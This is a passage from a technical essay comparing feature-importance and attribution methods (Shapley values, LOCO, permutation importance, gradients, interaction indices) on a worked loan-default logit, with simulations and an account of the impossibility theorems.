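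Permutation importance shuffles one feature among the borrowers. If a borrower's debt changes from x₁ to another borrower's x₁′, the logit changes by β₁(x₁′ − x₁). The difference between two independent draws has variance 2, so the mean squared change is 2β₁². In a linear regression with the correct coefficients, this equals the rise in squared error. Correlation has a small effect on the rise in log loss, which analysts normally use for classifiers. Shuffling debt raises the log loss by about 0.18 in the loan model, compared with 0.20 if the features were uncorrelated.

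### Scores that depend on the correlation

The conditional Shapley value averages hidden features given the revealed ones. For two standardised, jointly normal features, knowing x₁ makes the expected value of x₂ equal to ρx₁, so the expected logits are:

- nothing revealed: 0
- x₁ revealed: (β₁ + ρβ₂)x₁
- x₂ revealed: (β₂ + ρβ₁)x₂
- both revealed: β₁x₁ + β₂x₂

Feature 1 comes first in one order and last in the other. Its credit is half of (β₁ + ρβ₂)x₁ plus half of what it adds once x₂ is known, which is β₁x₁ − ρβ₁x₂. Adding the halves gives

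φ₁ = β₁x₁ + ½ρ(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

and φ₂ follows by swapping the subscripts. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, prints the same pair of formulas. The factor β₁ + ρβ₂ is the coefficient that the linear rule gives x₁ after x₂ is dropped, so half of a conditional Shapley value is a proxy effect plus the original coefficient, obtained without refitting anything.

For the borrower at (1, 1), debt gets ½ × 1.4 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.8 and card use gets ½ × 1.3 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.7. The scores are nearly equal, although one coefficient is twice the other. With β = (1, 0), debt gets 0.6 and card use gets 0.4, even though changing card use would not change this model's output. Card use gets this credit in the ordering where it comes first, because a card use value of 1 raises the expected debt from 0 to 0.8.

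LOCO compares the full model with the best model that lacks the feature. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) defines it as the mean squared difference between the two predictions, which is also the increase in squared error after refitting. For a linear model it equals βⱼ² times the variance of feature j that remains once the others are known. For the loan logit, this gives 1 × 0.36 for debt and 0.25 × 0.36 for card use. Refitting the logistic model without debt gives 0.37 instead of 0.36, because attenuation moves the new coefficient slightly further from the full model. At ρ = 0.99 the score of debt falls to 0.02. The lender could then drop debt with almost no loss of accuracy, so the score is correct, but a reader could easily conclude that default has little to do with debt.

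Other statisticians had suggested that Shapley values solve this problem, since two duplicates would share credit instead of both getting zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman disagree. If the value of a set of features is how well the best model using them predicts, a feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of its LOCO scores in all the smaller models. On the loan logit, debt gets ½ × 1.96 + ½ × 0.36 = 1.16 and card use gets 0.89, which add up to the logit's variance of 2.05. When d features are identical and only the first has a nonzero coefficient β, each gets β²/d, which is tiny if d is large. When the first has a coefficient of zero and the others each have γ, the first still gets an equal share of the total, γ²(d − 1)²/d. (The paper prints γ²d², which is more than there is to share.)

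Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend normalised LOCO, which divides LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain, as the simplest reliable choice. On a linear logit this gives β², or 1 and 0.25 for the lender, at any correlation below 1. For exact duplicates the ratio is zero over zero, which they consider right because no data could show how the effect divides. They also tried computing LOCO as if the feature were independent of the rest, a correction they call "a Faustian bargain". It removes correlation from the definition in nonlinear models too, but requires predictions for combinations of values that hardly occur in the data. In a simulation where one feature was roughly three times the square of another, the estimate was badly biased. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) likewise treats Shapley values mainly as a benchmark, because going through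 every submodel takes so much computation.

### The dispute over unused features

Researchers disagree about whether a feature with a coefficient of zero should get a nonzero score. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that it should not. In their example, two binary features are always equal, and the model outputs the value of the first. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average, and the conditional Shapley value gives half of that difference to the second feature, which the model ignores.

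Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the difference between a borrower's actual debt and the number someone enters into the model. The output depends only on the numbers entered. Changing one entry doesn't change the distribution of the others, so averaging them over the whole population gives exactly the effect of the change, whatever causes debt and card use in the world. This matters in practice for SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values. Its developers, Lundberg and Lee, had defined the conditional version and computed the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal version better and warn against replacing it with a more accurate estimate of the conditional one.

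Rozenfeld also shows where the conditional scores come from. If debt caused card use, a causal version of the score would give debt 1.4, which includes its effect through card use, and give card use the 0.1 it adds. If card use caused debt, the scores would be 0.2 and 1.3. The conditional Shapley values of 0.8 and 0.7 are the averages of these two incompatible cases. Rozenfeld concludes that nobody should use the conditional version with correlated features. The argument is a good reason not to read 0.8 and 0.7 as effects of changing either feature, but a weaker objection to reading them as measures of information, since the lender can learn something about debt from card use whichever way the causation runs. *Causal Shapley Values* proposes an alternative in which the analyst supplies whatever is known about the causal order and the method separates each feature's direct effect from its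 effect through other features.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional Shapley values in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, objecting that a model's formula is partly arbitrary when features are strongly related. If card use were an exact copy of debt, the logits 1.5x₁ and 1.5x₂ would yield the same prediction for each real borrower. The marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) would be 1.5 and 0 for the first formula and 0 and 1.5 for the second, whereas both conditional values would be 0.75 under either formula.

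They showed that someone can exploit this in a trained network. Their network predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained it further, penalizing dependence on sex, until the marginal score for sex was zero. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original in 98.5% of cases, and the two had similar conditional scores. An auditor who saw only the marginal score would have concluded that the network no longer distinguished between men and women. The marginal score was accurate in a narrow sense, because changing the entry for sex alone no longer affected the output.

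Frye and colleagues also report cases where the marginal version fails to describe how a model reaches its predictions. They generated data with 20 features that normally agree and made outliers in which the first five disagree with the rest. A forest-based detector found every outlier. The marginal scores failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest, while the conditional scores failed far less often. The marginal version had created artificial outliers by mixing values from different data points, and its scores partly reflected the detector's response to them. This cannot happen on the loan logit, which applies the same two coefficients to implausible borrowers as to real ones. It requires a model that behaves differently away from the data than on it, as most networks do.

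Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a "catch-22". They accept the objection to unrealistic inputs, and add that a developer can build a model that discriminates against real people but behaves well on the artificial combinations used for the explanation. But the conditional version requires estimating a separate distribution for every subset of features, and its results depend on which features the analyst includes.

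Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a duplicated feature, and their example also applies to the loan model. Suppose the lender records card use twice under different names, and the coefficients of the two copies sum to the original 0.5. No prediction changes, but the conditional Shapley value of debt drops from 0.8 to 0.6, and each copy of card use gets 0.45. The total for card use rises from 0.7 to 0.9, which is now more than debt, because card use is recorded twice. The marginal values remain 1 for debt and 0.5 for the two copies together. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different figures if only one counted a sensitive feature and its perfect proxy separately.

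Chen and colleagues' loan experiment supported the marginal version, but their experiment with gene data supports the conditional one. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise, and fitted a lasso. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because the conditional values gave some credit to genes the lasso had dropped. But marginal values worked about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, whose added L2 penalty spreads weight across correlated genes during fitting. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing to compute the conditional values took six hours.

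The marginal value therefore suits the rejected loan applicant, and the conditional value suits a search for candidate genes. Kumar and colleagues' example counts against using the conditional value even in such a search, because the list of features is usually arbitrary.

### When averaging equals refitting

The equality that Covert and colleagues proved between averaging a full model's probabilities and refitting follows from the law of total probability. For the lender, this law gives

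P(default | x₂) = ∫ P(default | x₁, x₂) p(x₁ | x₂) dx₁

The left side is the best possible prediction from card use alone, which a sufficiently flexible model would learn if the lender trained it without the debt feature. The right side averages the probabilities from a full model, which uses both features, over the debts that occur at that level of card use. The two sides are equal if the full model's probabilities are the true ones. This equality does not depend on logits, coefficients or the form of the model, so it also holds for a neural network.

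At x₂ = 1 the average probability corresponds to a logit of 1.21, and at x₂ = 3 to a logit of 3.73. The refitted logistic model, with a coefficient of 1.23, gives 1.23 and 3.68. The values differ slightly because the true curve for card use alone is not quite logistic, and refitting can only find the closest logistic curve. A fixed model with a coefficient of 0.5 on card use therefore gives almost the same predictions as the refitted model once debt is averaged out.

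The full model's averaged predictions equal the refitted model's predictions only under certain conditions. The full model must predict the true probabilities, or at least its errors must average to zero at each level of card use. An overconfident network doesn't meet this condition, so its averaged predictions will differ from those of a well-trained smaller network. The averaging must be done on probabilities, not logits, and must use the real distribution of the missing feature given the others. The refitted model must also come close to the best prediction its inputs allow, which training does not guarantee.

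Frye and colleagues tested the equality in a setting where most of these conditions were easy to meet. They predicted whether a person had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features about drug use, few enough to estimate the conditional distributions by counting. They computed conditional Shapley values for one random forest. They then trained 1,024 forests, one for each subset of features, and divided the accuracy gained by adding features among those features. The two sets of scores agreed, but the single forest's marginal Shapley values differed from both.

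The equality also means that LOCO can be a property of one fixed model. Verdinelli and Wasserman note that LOCO equals the average variance of the full model's prediction when only the other features are known. For the loan logit, the variance when card use is known but debt is not is 0.36, which is the LOCO score of debt. A researcher with a good model of the inputs could in principle compute LOCO for a large network without training a second one.

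### A feature that predicts nothing by itself

Card use is important by every score so far when its coefficient is 0.5. The scores are less consistent for suppressors, which help only by cancelling noise in another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how common methods score a suppressor. In its example, the class z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature x₁ is z plus noise with variance 0.8, and x₂ is only noise, with variance 0.5. The two noise terms have a correlation of 0.8.

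On its own, x₂ classifies no better than a coin toss. It does reveal much of the noise in x₁, however, and the best estimate of that noise is about 1.01x₂. Subtracting it reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29 and the share of wrong classifications from 13% to 3%. The optimal logit follows from the ratio of the two normal densities:

logit = 6.94x₁ − 7.03x₂

Scaled to length 1, the weights are 0.70 for x₁ and −0.71 for x₂, so x₂, which carries no information about the class, has the slightly larger weight in magnitude. Dropping x₂ and refitting the model lowers the coefficient of x₁ from 6.9 to 2.5. The proxy effect and the attenuation both contribute to this fall. The omission formula overstates it, giving about 1.9, because x₁ clusters around two values and is far from normally distributed.

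The table gives each method's scores for the scaled weights. The Shapley values are for a case at x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.5.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Setting the weight to zero, rise in squared error | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance, rise in squared error | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Marginal Shapley value | 1.05 | −0.36 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.75 | −0.06 |
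| LOCO, rise in wrong classifications after refitting | 47 points | 10 points |
| Pattern | 0.91 | 0 |

Integrated gradients gives the same scores as the marginal Shapley value if the baseline is zero. Wilming and colleagues print a formula with squared inputs, which does not follow from the method's definition, but the score of x₂ is nonzero under both formulas. The conditional Shapley value of x₂ is small in this case but can be larger at other inputs. At x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0, it is 0.12, while the marginal value is 0. The conditional value is nonzero there because a zero on x₂ suggests that the high value of x₁ is not due to noise.

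The pattern in the last row is calculated with a method that Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014. It multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the features, which gives the covariance between each feature and the model's output. Unlike a weight, which measures how the output responds when one input changes, a pattern measures how a feature typically differs between cases with high and low output. The pattern for x₂ is zero because the positive contribution through x₁ exactly cancels the contribution of its own negative weight. Wilming and colleagues use the covariance within each class, which lowers the score of x₁ from 0.91 to 0.20 but leaves x₂ at zero.

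For the loan logit, the pattern is (β₁ + ρβ₂, β₂ + ρβ₁), or 1.4 for debt and 1.3 for card use. These are the coefficients each feature would have alone in the model under the linear rule. If β₂ is 0, card use still gets 0.8. The conversion therefore removes credit from suppressors but gives credit to unused features that correlate with used ones.

Wilming and colleagues tentatively adopt a definition under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that most practical uses of importance scores require this association, and list eleven methods that can mark features as important without it, including both versions of SHAP. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model adjusts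 for age. A doctor who sees age highlighted may then reject the model as wrong, or look for a link between age and the disease that does not exist. Similarly, a high score for a protected attribute such as gender may only mean that the model uses it to remove related variation from another feature.

A model does, however, use its suppressors. Changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed changes the output, and retraining without x₂ produces four times as many errors. Verdinelli and Wasserman take it as an axiom that a feature's importance is zero only if the best prediction does not depend on it. When a suppressor is present, no score can satisfy both that axiom and the requirement of Haufe and colleagues. The definition based on association also considers each feature separately, but among cases with the same x₁, the value of x₂ carries information about the class, and the model uses that information.

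Haufe and colleagues question whether "using a feature" has a clear meaning. In their second example, x₁ equals the outcome minus x₂, so the model x₁ + x₂ recovers the outcome perfectly and its output is independent of x₂. If something in the world raised x₂, x₁ would fall by the same amount, leaving the output unchanged. If a clerk raised only the recorded value of x₂, the output would rise. The gradient correctly gives the effect of the clerk's change but not of the change in the world, because real features are distinct from model inputs, as Janzing and colleagues argued.

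An analyst can avoid the most common misreadings of a linear model by checking both weights and patterns. A suppressor has a large weight and a pattern near zero, while an unused proxy has a weight of zero and a large pattern. Neither value alone distinguishes these cases from a feature that both predicts the outcome and enters the formula.

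## What mathematics shows once the model is nonlinear

In the loan model, the same two coefficients apply to every borrower and change only if the lender refits the model. In a nonlinear model, a feature's effect depends on the input, so replacing one feature can change the effect of another even though the parameters stay fixed.

### Coefficients that change with the input

Suppose the lender uses the larger of the two features as the logit:

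max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

A network with one hidden ReLU unit, whose activation function is max(0, u), and a direct connection from x₂ computes this logit exactly. For a borrower with debt x₁ = 1.0 and card use x₂ = 0.9, the logit is 1.0. Its local coefficients (the components of the gradient) are (1, 0), so a small change in card use has no effect on the logit. If the lender sets debt to zero, the logit falls to 0.9 and the local coefficients become (0, 1).

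This resembles the proxy effect, but correlation does not cause it. The same switch would happen if debt and card use were independent. It does not happen for a borrower at (1.0, −0.5), because a debt of zero is still larger than a card use of −0.5.

The table compares the maximum with the additive logit ½x₁ + ½x₂ for the borrower at (1.0, 0.9).

| Replacement | Fall in max(x₁, x₂) | Fall in ½x₁ + ½x₂ |
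|---|---|---|
| Debt set to 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Card use set to 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Sum of the two single falls | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Both set to 0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

An analyst who removed one feature at a time from the maximum would conclude that neither matters much. This results from the shape of the function, whereas near-duplicates in the loan model had LOCO scores near zero because they were correlated in the data.

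*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a similar case, in which a small network's output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to zero doesn't change the output, and the gradient is also zero. The paper's method, DeepLIFT, avoids this problem by comparing every activation with its value on a reference input. Its basic rule still gives misleading scores for the minimum of two inputs, because it assigns all the credit to the smaller one.

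Integrated gradients does much the same with the maximum. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1.0, 0.9), debt is always the larger feature, so debt gets 1.0 and card use gets 0. Shapley values that use zero for a missing feature give 0.55 and 0.45. Both pairs add up to the logit, and they differ only because Shapley values switch the features on one at a time, while integrated gradients raises them together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the path among five choices that a study should report, along with the reference input and the distribution of replacement values.

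*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) explains why these two methods agreed on the loan model. It considers methods that meet three conditions: the scores add up to the output's difference from a baseline, a feature that never affects the output scores zero, and the scores for a linear combination of models are the same combination of each model's scores. On a smooth model, each feature's score under any such method equals the gradient for that feature times its difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the model's greatest curvature limits the size of the remainder. A linear logit has no curvature, so the remainder is zero and the methods must agree. The maximum is not smooth where x₁ = x₂, so the limit no longer applies there.

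### What duplicated features leave undetermined

The maximum can also be written as ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½|x₁ − x₂|. The last term is zero for any borrower whose two values are equal, so if x₁ = x₂ throughout the data, nothing distinguishes the maximum from the average. More generally, every function of the form

f(x₁, x₂) = ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂ + h(x₁ − x₂), with h(0) = 0

makes the same predictions on such data, whatever the number a and the function h. If h is zero everywhere and a is ½, the attributions at (1, 1) against a baseline of zero are (½, ½). If a is 5, they are (5, −4). A test set from the same population cannot reveal which of these functions the lender has.

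Some quantities are the same for the whole family. Setting both features to zero always lowers the output by 1, because the point (0, 0) satisfies x₁ = x₂. The conditional Shapley values are always (½, ½). But setting debt alone to zero lowers the output by a − h(−1), and the data contain no information about a or h(−1). The data therefore determine the total but not how it is split between the two features, as with the logistic coefficients of near-duplicates.

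Real features are rarely exact copies, so the data usually contain some evidence about h. At ρ = 0.8, the maximum of the two features exceeds their mean by 0.25 on average, a gap one could detect in a large sample. At ρ = 0.99, the average gap is only 0.06.

A penalised logistic regression has no h, and its penalty determines how the weight is split between duplicates. An L2 penalty splits it evenly, so anyone with the same data and penalty gets the same answer. In a network, the random starting weights and the course of training determine both a and h. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the error with respect to that weight. When x₁ = x₂ for every borrower, the derivatives for the two weights into a hidden unit are identical, so both weights change by the same amount. Their difference keeps its random starting value unless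 weight decay shrinks it. Even a logistic regression trained this way without a penalty would reach (½, ½) from a start at (0, 0), but (5, −4) from a start at (4.5, −4.5). Networks trained on the same data can therefore give different scores.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a theorem about rankings in *The Attribution Impossibility*. Suppose training can produce one model in which debt has a higher importance score than card use, and another in which the order is reversed. Then any fixed ranking that puts one feature above the other must disagree with one of the models. The four-line proof follows almost directly from the assumption. The theorem does not apply to an L2-penalised logistic regression on fixed data, because only one model fits best.

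Their numerical claims are weaker. They predict that boosted trees, which are trained in sequence to correct earlier errors, give one of two features correlated at 0.9 5.3 times the credit of the other, but their own simulations gave ratios between 1.3 and 2.5. They also claim that an L1 penalty keeps exactly one feature from any correlated group, but on the loan data a small enough penalty keeps both debt and card use. They propose averaging the scores over many trained models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable, which would give (½, ½) here.

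### Replacement away from the data

Setting debt to zero for the borrower at (1, 1) requires evaluating the model at (0, 1), an input that no borrower resembles. Frye and colleagues describe the general case, in which d hidden quantities generate n features. The features then satisfy n − d constraints, and replacing some features independently of the others usually breaks those constraints. Two duplicated features have one constraint, x₁ = x₂, while an image with thousands of pixels may have thousands.

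*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) assumes that the data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. It proves that for a given classifier and almost any target explanation, a second classifier exists that agrees with the first on all the data and closely reproduces the target. This is possible because the gradient includes every direction, and most directions lead off the surface, where the data don't constrain the classifier. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows that marginal Shapley values can also differ greatly from those of the true function, even when the model makes no errors on the data.

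These proofs show that such models exist, but not whether ordinary training produces them. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) gives an example where training does produce one. In the example, the outcome is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is correlated with x₁ but has no effect on the outcome. A random forest fitted to these data predicts poorly at many of the shuffled points, which inflates the scores of correlated features.

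*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes shuffling a feature only in ways consistent with the values of the other features. One of its methods transforms each feature to a normal distribution, generates replacements there, and transforms them back. If the transformed features are jointly normal, the new points follow the original distribution. For exact duplicates, though, the only debt value compatible with x₂ = 1 is 1, so the replacement changes nothing and both features score zero. The method avoids arbitrary scores, but it cannot divide importance between duplicates because the data contain no information about how to do so.

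### Interactions

A function of two yes-or-no features has four values. Measured from its value at (0, 0), it takes three numbers to describe: the effect of each feature alone and their interaction,

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

With two features, one score per feature gives only two numbers. The table shows what those scores leave out for three logical functions and the average, all of which equal 0 at (0, 0). The scores are for the input (1, 1), with zero as the replacement value.

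| Function | Output at (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Output at (1, 1) | Fall when one feature goes to 0 | Fall when both do | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½, ½ | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0, 0 | −2 |

The average, AND and OR of two binary features have the same Shapley values at (1, 1), although removing one feature halves the average, reduces AND to zero and leaves OR unchanged. If the two features are duplicates, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. The three functions agree on both inputs, so the data cannot determine even the sign of the interaction.

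Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of two features is on. Its scores are zero at (1, 1), the same as at (0, 0). Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, found the same with integrated gradients on a network that computes exclusive-or. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients again, to the scores, and distinguishes the two inputs by finding a negative interaction between the features at (1, 1).

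In an example from language, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) classified the sentence "this movie was not bad" as positive. The words "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, even though "bad" alone counted as negative. A simpler network classified the sentence as negative, and most of its interactions were negative.

A logistic model can represent all four functions if the analyst adds the product x₁x₂ as a third feature. The product's coefficient is the interaction on the logit scale. The analyst must choose the products in advance, and even twenty features have 190 pairs. A network can form interactions during training without anyone specifying them, but it has no single parameter that equals the size of each one.

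The Shapley interaction index measures interactions using only the model's outputs. For a pair of features, it computes the four-term difference above for every possible set of other features present and takes a weighted average. With only two features, there is just one difference, so the index equals it. For the maximum at (1.0, 0.9), the index is 1.0 − 1.0 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.9. This equals the total fall from removing each feature separately, 0.1, minus the fall from removing both together, 1.0.

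With more features, there is more than one way to define an interaction score. *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the standard axioms determine a unique score for single features but not for interactions, so researchers have added different axioms and obtained different indices. Suppose the output is 1 only when three features are all on. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair ½. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) requires the scores to add up to the output. If the analyst stops at pairs, it divides the three-way interaction among them, so each pair gets ⅓. Both indices give the pairs positive scores even though no two of the features have any effect without the third.

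Computing time also grows quickly, because an exact calculation needs the output for all 2ᵈ combinations of d features. Janizek and colleagues approximated the index with 200 random samples on a five-layer network, and estimated that 1,000 inputs with 500 features each would take about 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians is faster with many features but needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation before computing the scores. For the maximum at (1.0, 0.9), the path from zero never crosses the ridge, so the result depends on how much smoothing the analyst applies.

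Other methods assume that most interactions are negligible. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the interactions it measured in language models were large. It cites an algorithm whose computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of features times the number of important interactions, instead of doubling with each feature. *SPEX* (2025) also estimates interactions from a limited number of masked inputs. In one question-answering example, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among the three sentences that people had marked as jointly necessary for the answer.

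### The impossibility theorem

Scores can be misleading even when the features are independent and do not interact. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves slightly from its current value. The person has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises or that it falls, and must choose between them using only the attribution. The theorem makes these assumptions:

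- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus its average over a baseline distribution.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function and baseline.
- The baseline puts some probability outside the range of values in question.
- The model class is rich enough to contain functions that behave in either way within that range and continue as straight lines outside it.

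Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values satisfy the first two conditions, and ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the last. The theorem shows that the worst-case probabilities of choosing correctly under each of the two hypotheses add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves.

The loan example shows how the proof works. Take a baseline of zero and a borrower at x₁ = x₂ = 1, and compare two logits:

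A: x₁ + 0.5x₂

B: 1.5x₁ − 2.5 ReLU(x₁ − 0.8) + 0.5x₂

Models A and B both output 1.5 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), and both methods give scores of 1 for debt and 0.5 for card use in either model. But at (1, 1), more debt raises the logit in A and lowers it in B, where the slope changes from 1.5 to −1 at x₁ = 0.8. The general proof uses the same construction for any pair of behaviours. It keeps the function fixed near the borrower and extends it outside that range with a straight line, whose slope is set to give the required score. Under completeness and linearity, the score depends on the function's average over the baseline, which the slope can shift freely.

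The proof does not involve correlation, so decorrelating the features would not help. The theorem does not apply to a linear logit, because its slope is the same near the borrower as everywhere else, which violates the richness assumption. Conditional Shapley values are not linear in the theorem's sense, since debt's score of 0.8 in the loan model depends partly on the coefficient of card use. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for them but leave it to future work. Caraker and colleagues incorrectly describe the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values have both properties.

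Because a worst-case theorem does not show that scores usually fail, Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average result for a simple family of one-feature curves with a random coefficient. For these curves, the sign of the score differs from that of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and varied individual features by up to 10% of their range. Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

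Part of this result comes from how the experiment used the scores, which doesn't affect the theorem. The test predicted that raising a feature would raise the output if the feature's score exceeded a threshold, regardless of whether the feature was above or below the baseline. This rule would fail even on the loan model. For a borrower at x₁ = −1, debt gets a score of −1 against an average baseline, although more debt raises the logit. Dividing the score by the feature's signed difference from the baseline would fix this in a linear model. A baseline at each feature's minimum also avoids the problem, and integrated gradients generally did better with that baseline.

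### Questions that remain answerable

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can identify the effect of a sufficiently small change. The slope is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, so the gradient distinguishes them. However, in their proof they choose how small the change must be after fixing the model, while the proposition as printed uses one size for all models. A function can be flat at x₁ = 1 and rise steeply from 1.01, so the guarantee also needs a limit on how quickly the slope can change.

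Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach the same condition in a different way. They start with all the functions that match the model's prediction at a point, then keep those that would also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, as measured by how well its functions can fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general but informative if the slopes and curvature are small. Shapley values are uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. A developer could also make explanations informative by guaranteeing that they hold throughout a region around the input. The standard is strict because an explanation can rule out many functions and still leave a set that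 is just as complex.

For larger changes, the most direct approach is to evaluate the model at the relevant inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if the output has a known limit on how fast it can change. Suppose the output changes by at most one unit per unit of input, and the user wants to know whether moving a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random evaluations detect such an effect with a probability of about 92%, without false alarms. For ten features that vary together, the number of evaluations needed rises to roughly 20,000. Someone must still decide which inputs are realistic.

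Taimeskhanov and Garreau would give up completeness and keep only linearity. They assign scores to simple functions, each equal to 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and build other functions from these. One version scores a feature by holding it fixed and averaging the output over all values of the others. For the maximum of debt and card use at (1.0, 0.9), with both features between 0 and 1, this gives debt a score of 1 and card use a score of 0.905. Both features now count as important, but the scores no longer add up to the output, and the averaging weights all combinations of values equally, whether or not any borrower has them.

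## Simulations in which the correct importance is known

Simulations can show how often and by how much importance scores mislead, whereas proofs usually show only that they can. A researcher writes down the function that produces the outcome, generates data from it, fits a model and compares the model's scores with the known correct importance. The researcher can also set the correlation between features to any value, which real data do not allow.

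### Two sources of change in a logistic coefficient

Medical researchers often use a rule of thumb to decide whether to adjust for a background variable, or covariate, when estimating the effect of an exposure, such as high cholesterol, on a disease. If adding the covariate to the model changes the exposure's coefficient by 10% or more, they treat the covariate as a confounder, a variable that is related to both the exposure and the disease and distorts the estimated effect. In a logistic model, however, noncollapsibility also changes the coefficient. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021), in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, simulated confounding and noncollapsibility to find out when the rule fails.

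Schuster and colleagues simulated data sets with three normally distributed covariates, a yes-or-no exposure and a yes-or-no outcome. They varied the effects of the covariates on the exposure, the covariates on the outcome, and the exposure on the outcome, giving each effect seven values between −1.42 and 1.42. The samples had 250, 500, 750 or 1,000 people. They ran each of the 1,372 combinations 1,000 times.

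They estimated the exposure's coefficient in three ways: without the covariates, with them, and in a weighted model. The weighted model also leaves out the covariates, but it counts each person in inverse proportion to the probability, given the covariates, of the exposure that person actually had. Someone with high cholesterol whose covariates made it unlikely therefore counts as several people. After weighting, the exposure no longer correlates with the covariates, so the confounding is gone, while the odds ratio still describes the whole population. The total change then splits into two parts:

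confounding = coefficient without covariates − weighted coefficient

noncollapsibility = weighted coefficient − coefficient with covariates

In the loan model, the first part is the proxy effect and the second is attenuation. The first three rows of the table follow from the omission formula for logistic coefficients, and the last row comes from real data that Schuster and colleagues analysed.

| Case | Without covariate | Weighted | With covariate | Confounding | Noncollapsibility | Change when the covariate enters |
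|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both coefficients 1, ρ = 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.14 | +16% |
| Both coefficients 1, ρ = 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0% |
| Card use, with debt as covariate | 1.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.07 | −59% |
| High cholesterol, with physical activity as covariate | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.93 | −0.09 | 0.06 | +3% |

The 10% rule is wrong in the first two rows. It flags a covariate that has no relation to the exposure and, because the two effects cancel, misses one that confounds the comparison.

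The simulations showed the same pattern for a binary exposure. Confounding grew with the covariates' effects on the exposure and on the outcome, and was zero if either effect was zero. Noncollapsibility grew with the effects of the exposure and the covariates on the outcome, and always had the opposite sign to the exposure's effect. Sample size made little difference.

For the lender, this split nearly matches the one from Karlson and colleagues' method. The two methods differ when card use has a coefficient of zero. Leaving debt out of the model then gives card use a coefficient of 0.75. Schuster and colleagues' method counts all of this as confounding, while Karlson and colleagues' method counts 0.80 as confounding and −0.05 as rescaling. Weighting would also work badly on the loan data because it would rely on the few borrowers with heavy card use and little debt, and at a correlation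 of 0.8 the weights have infinite variance in theory.

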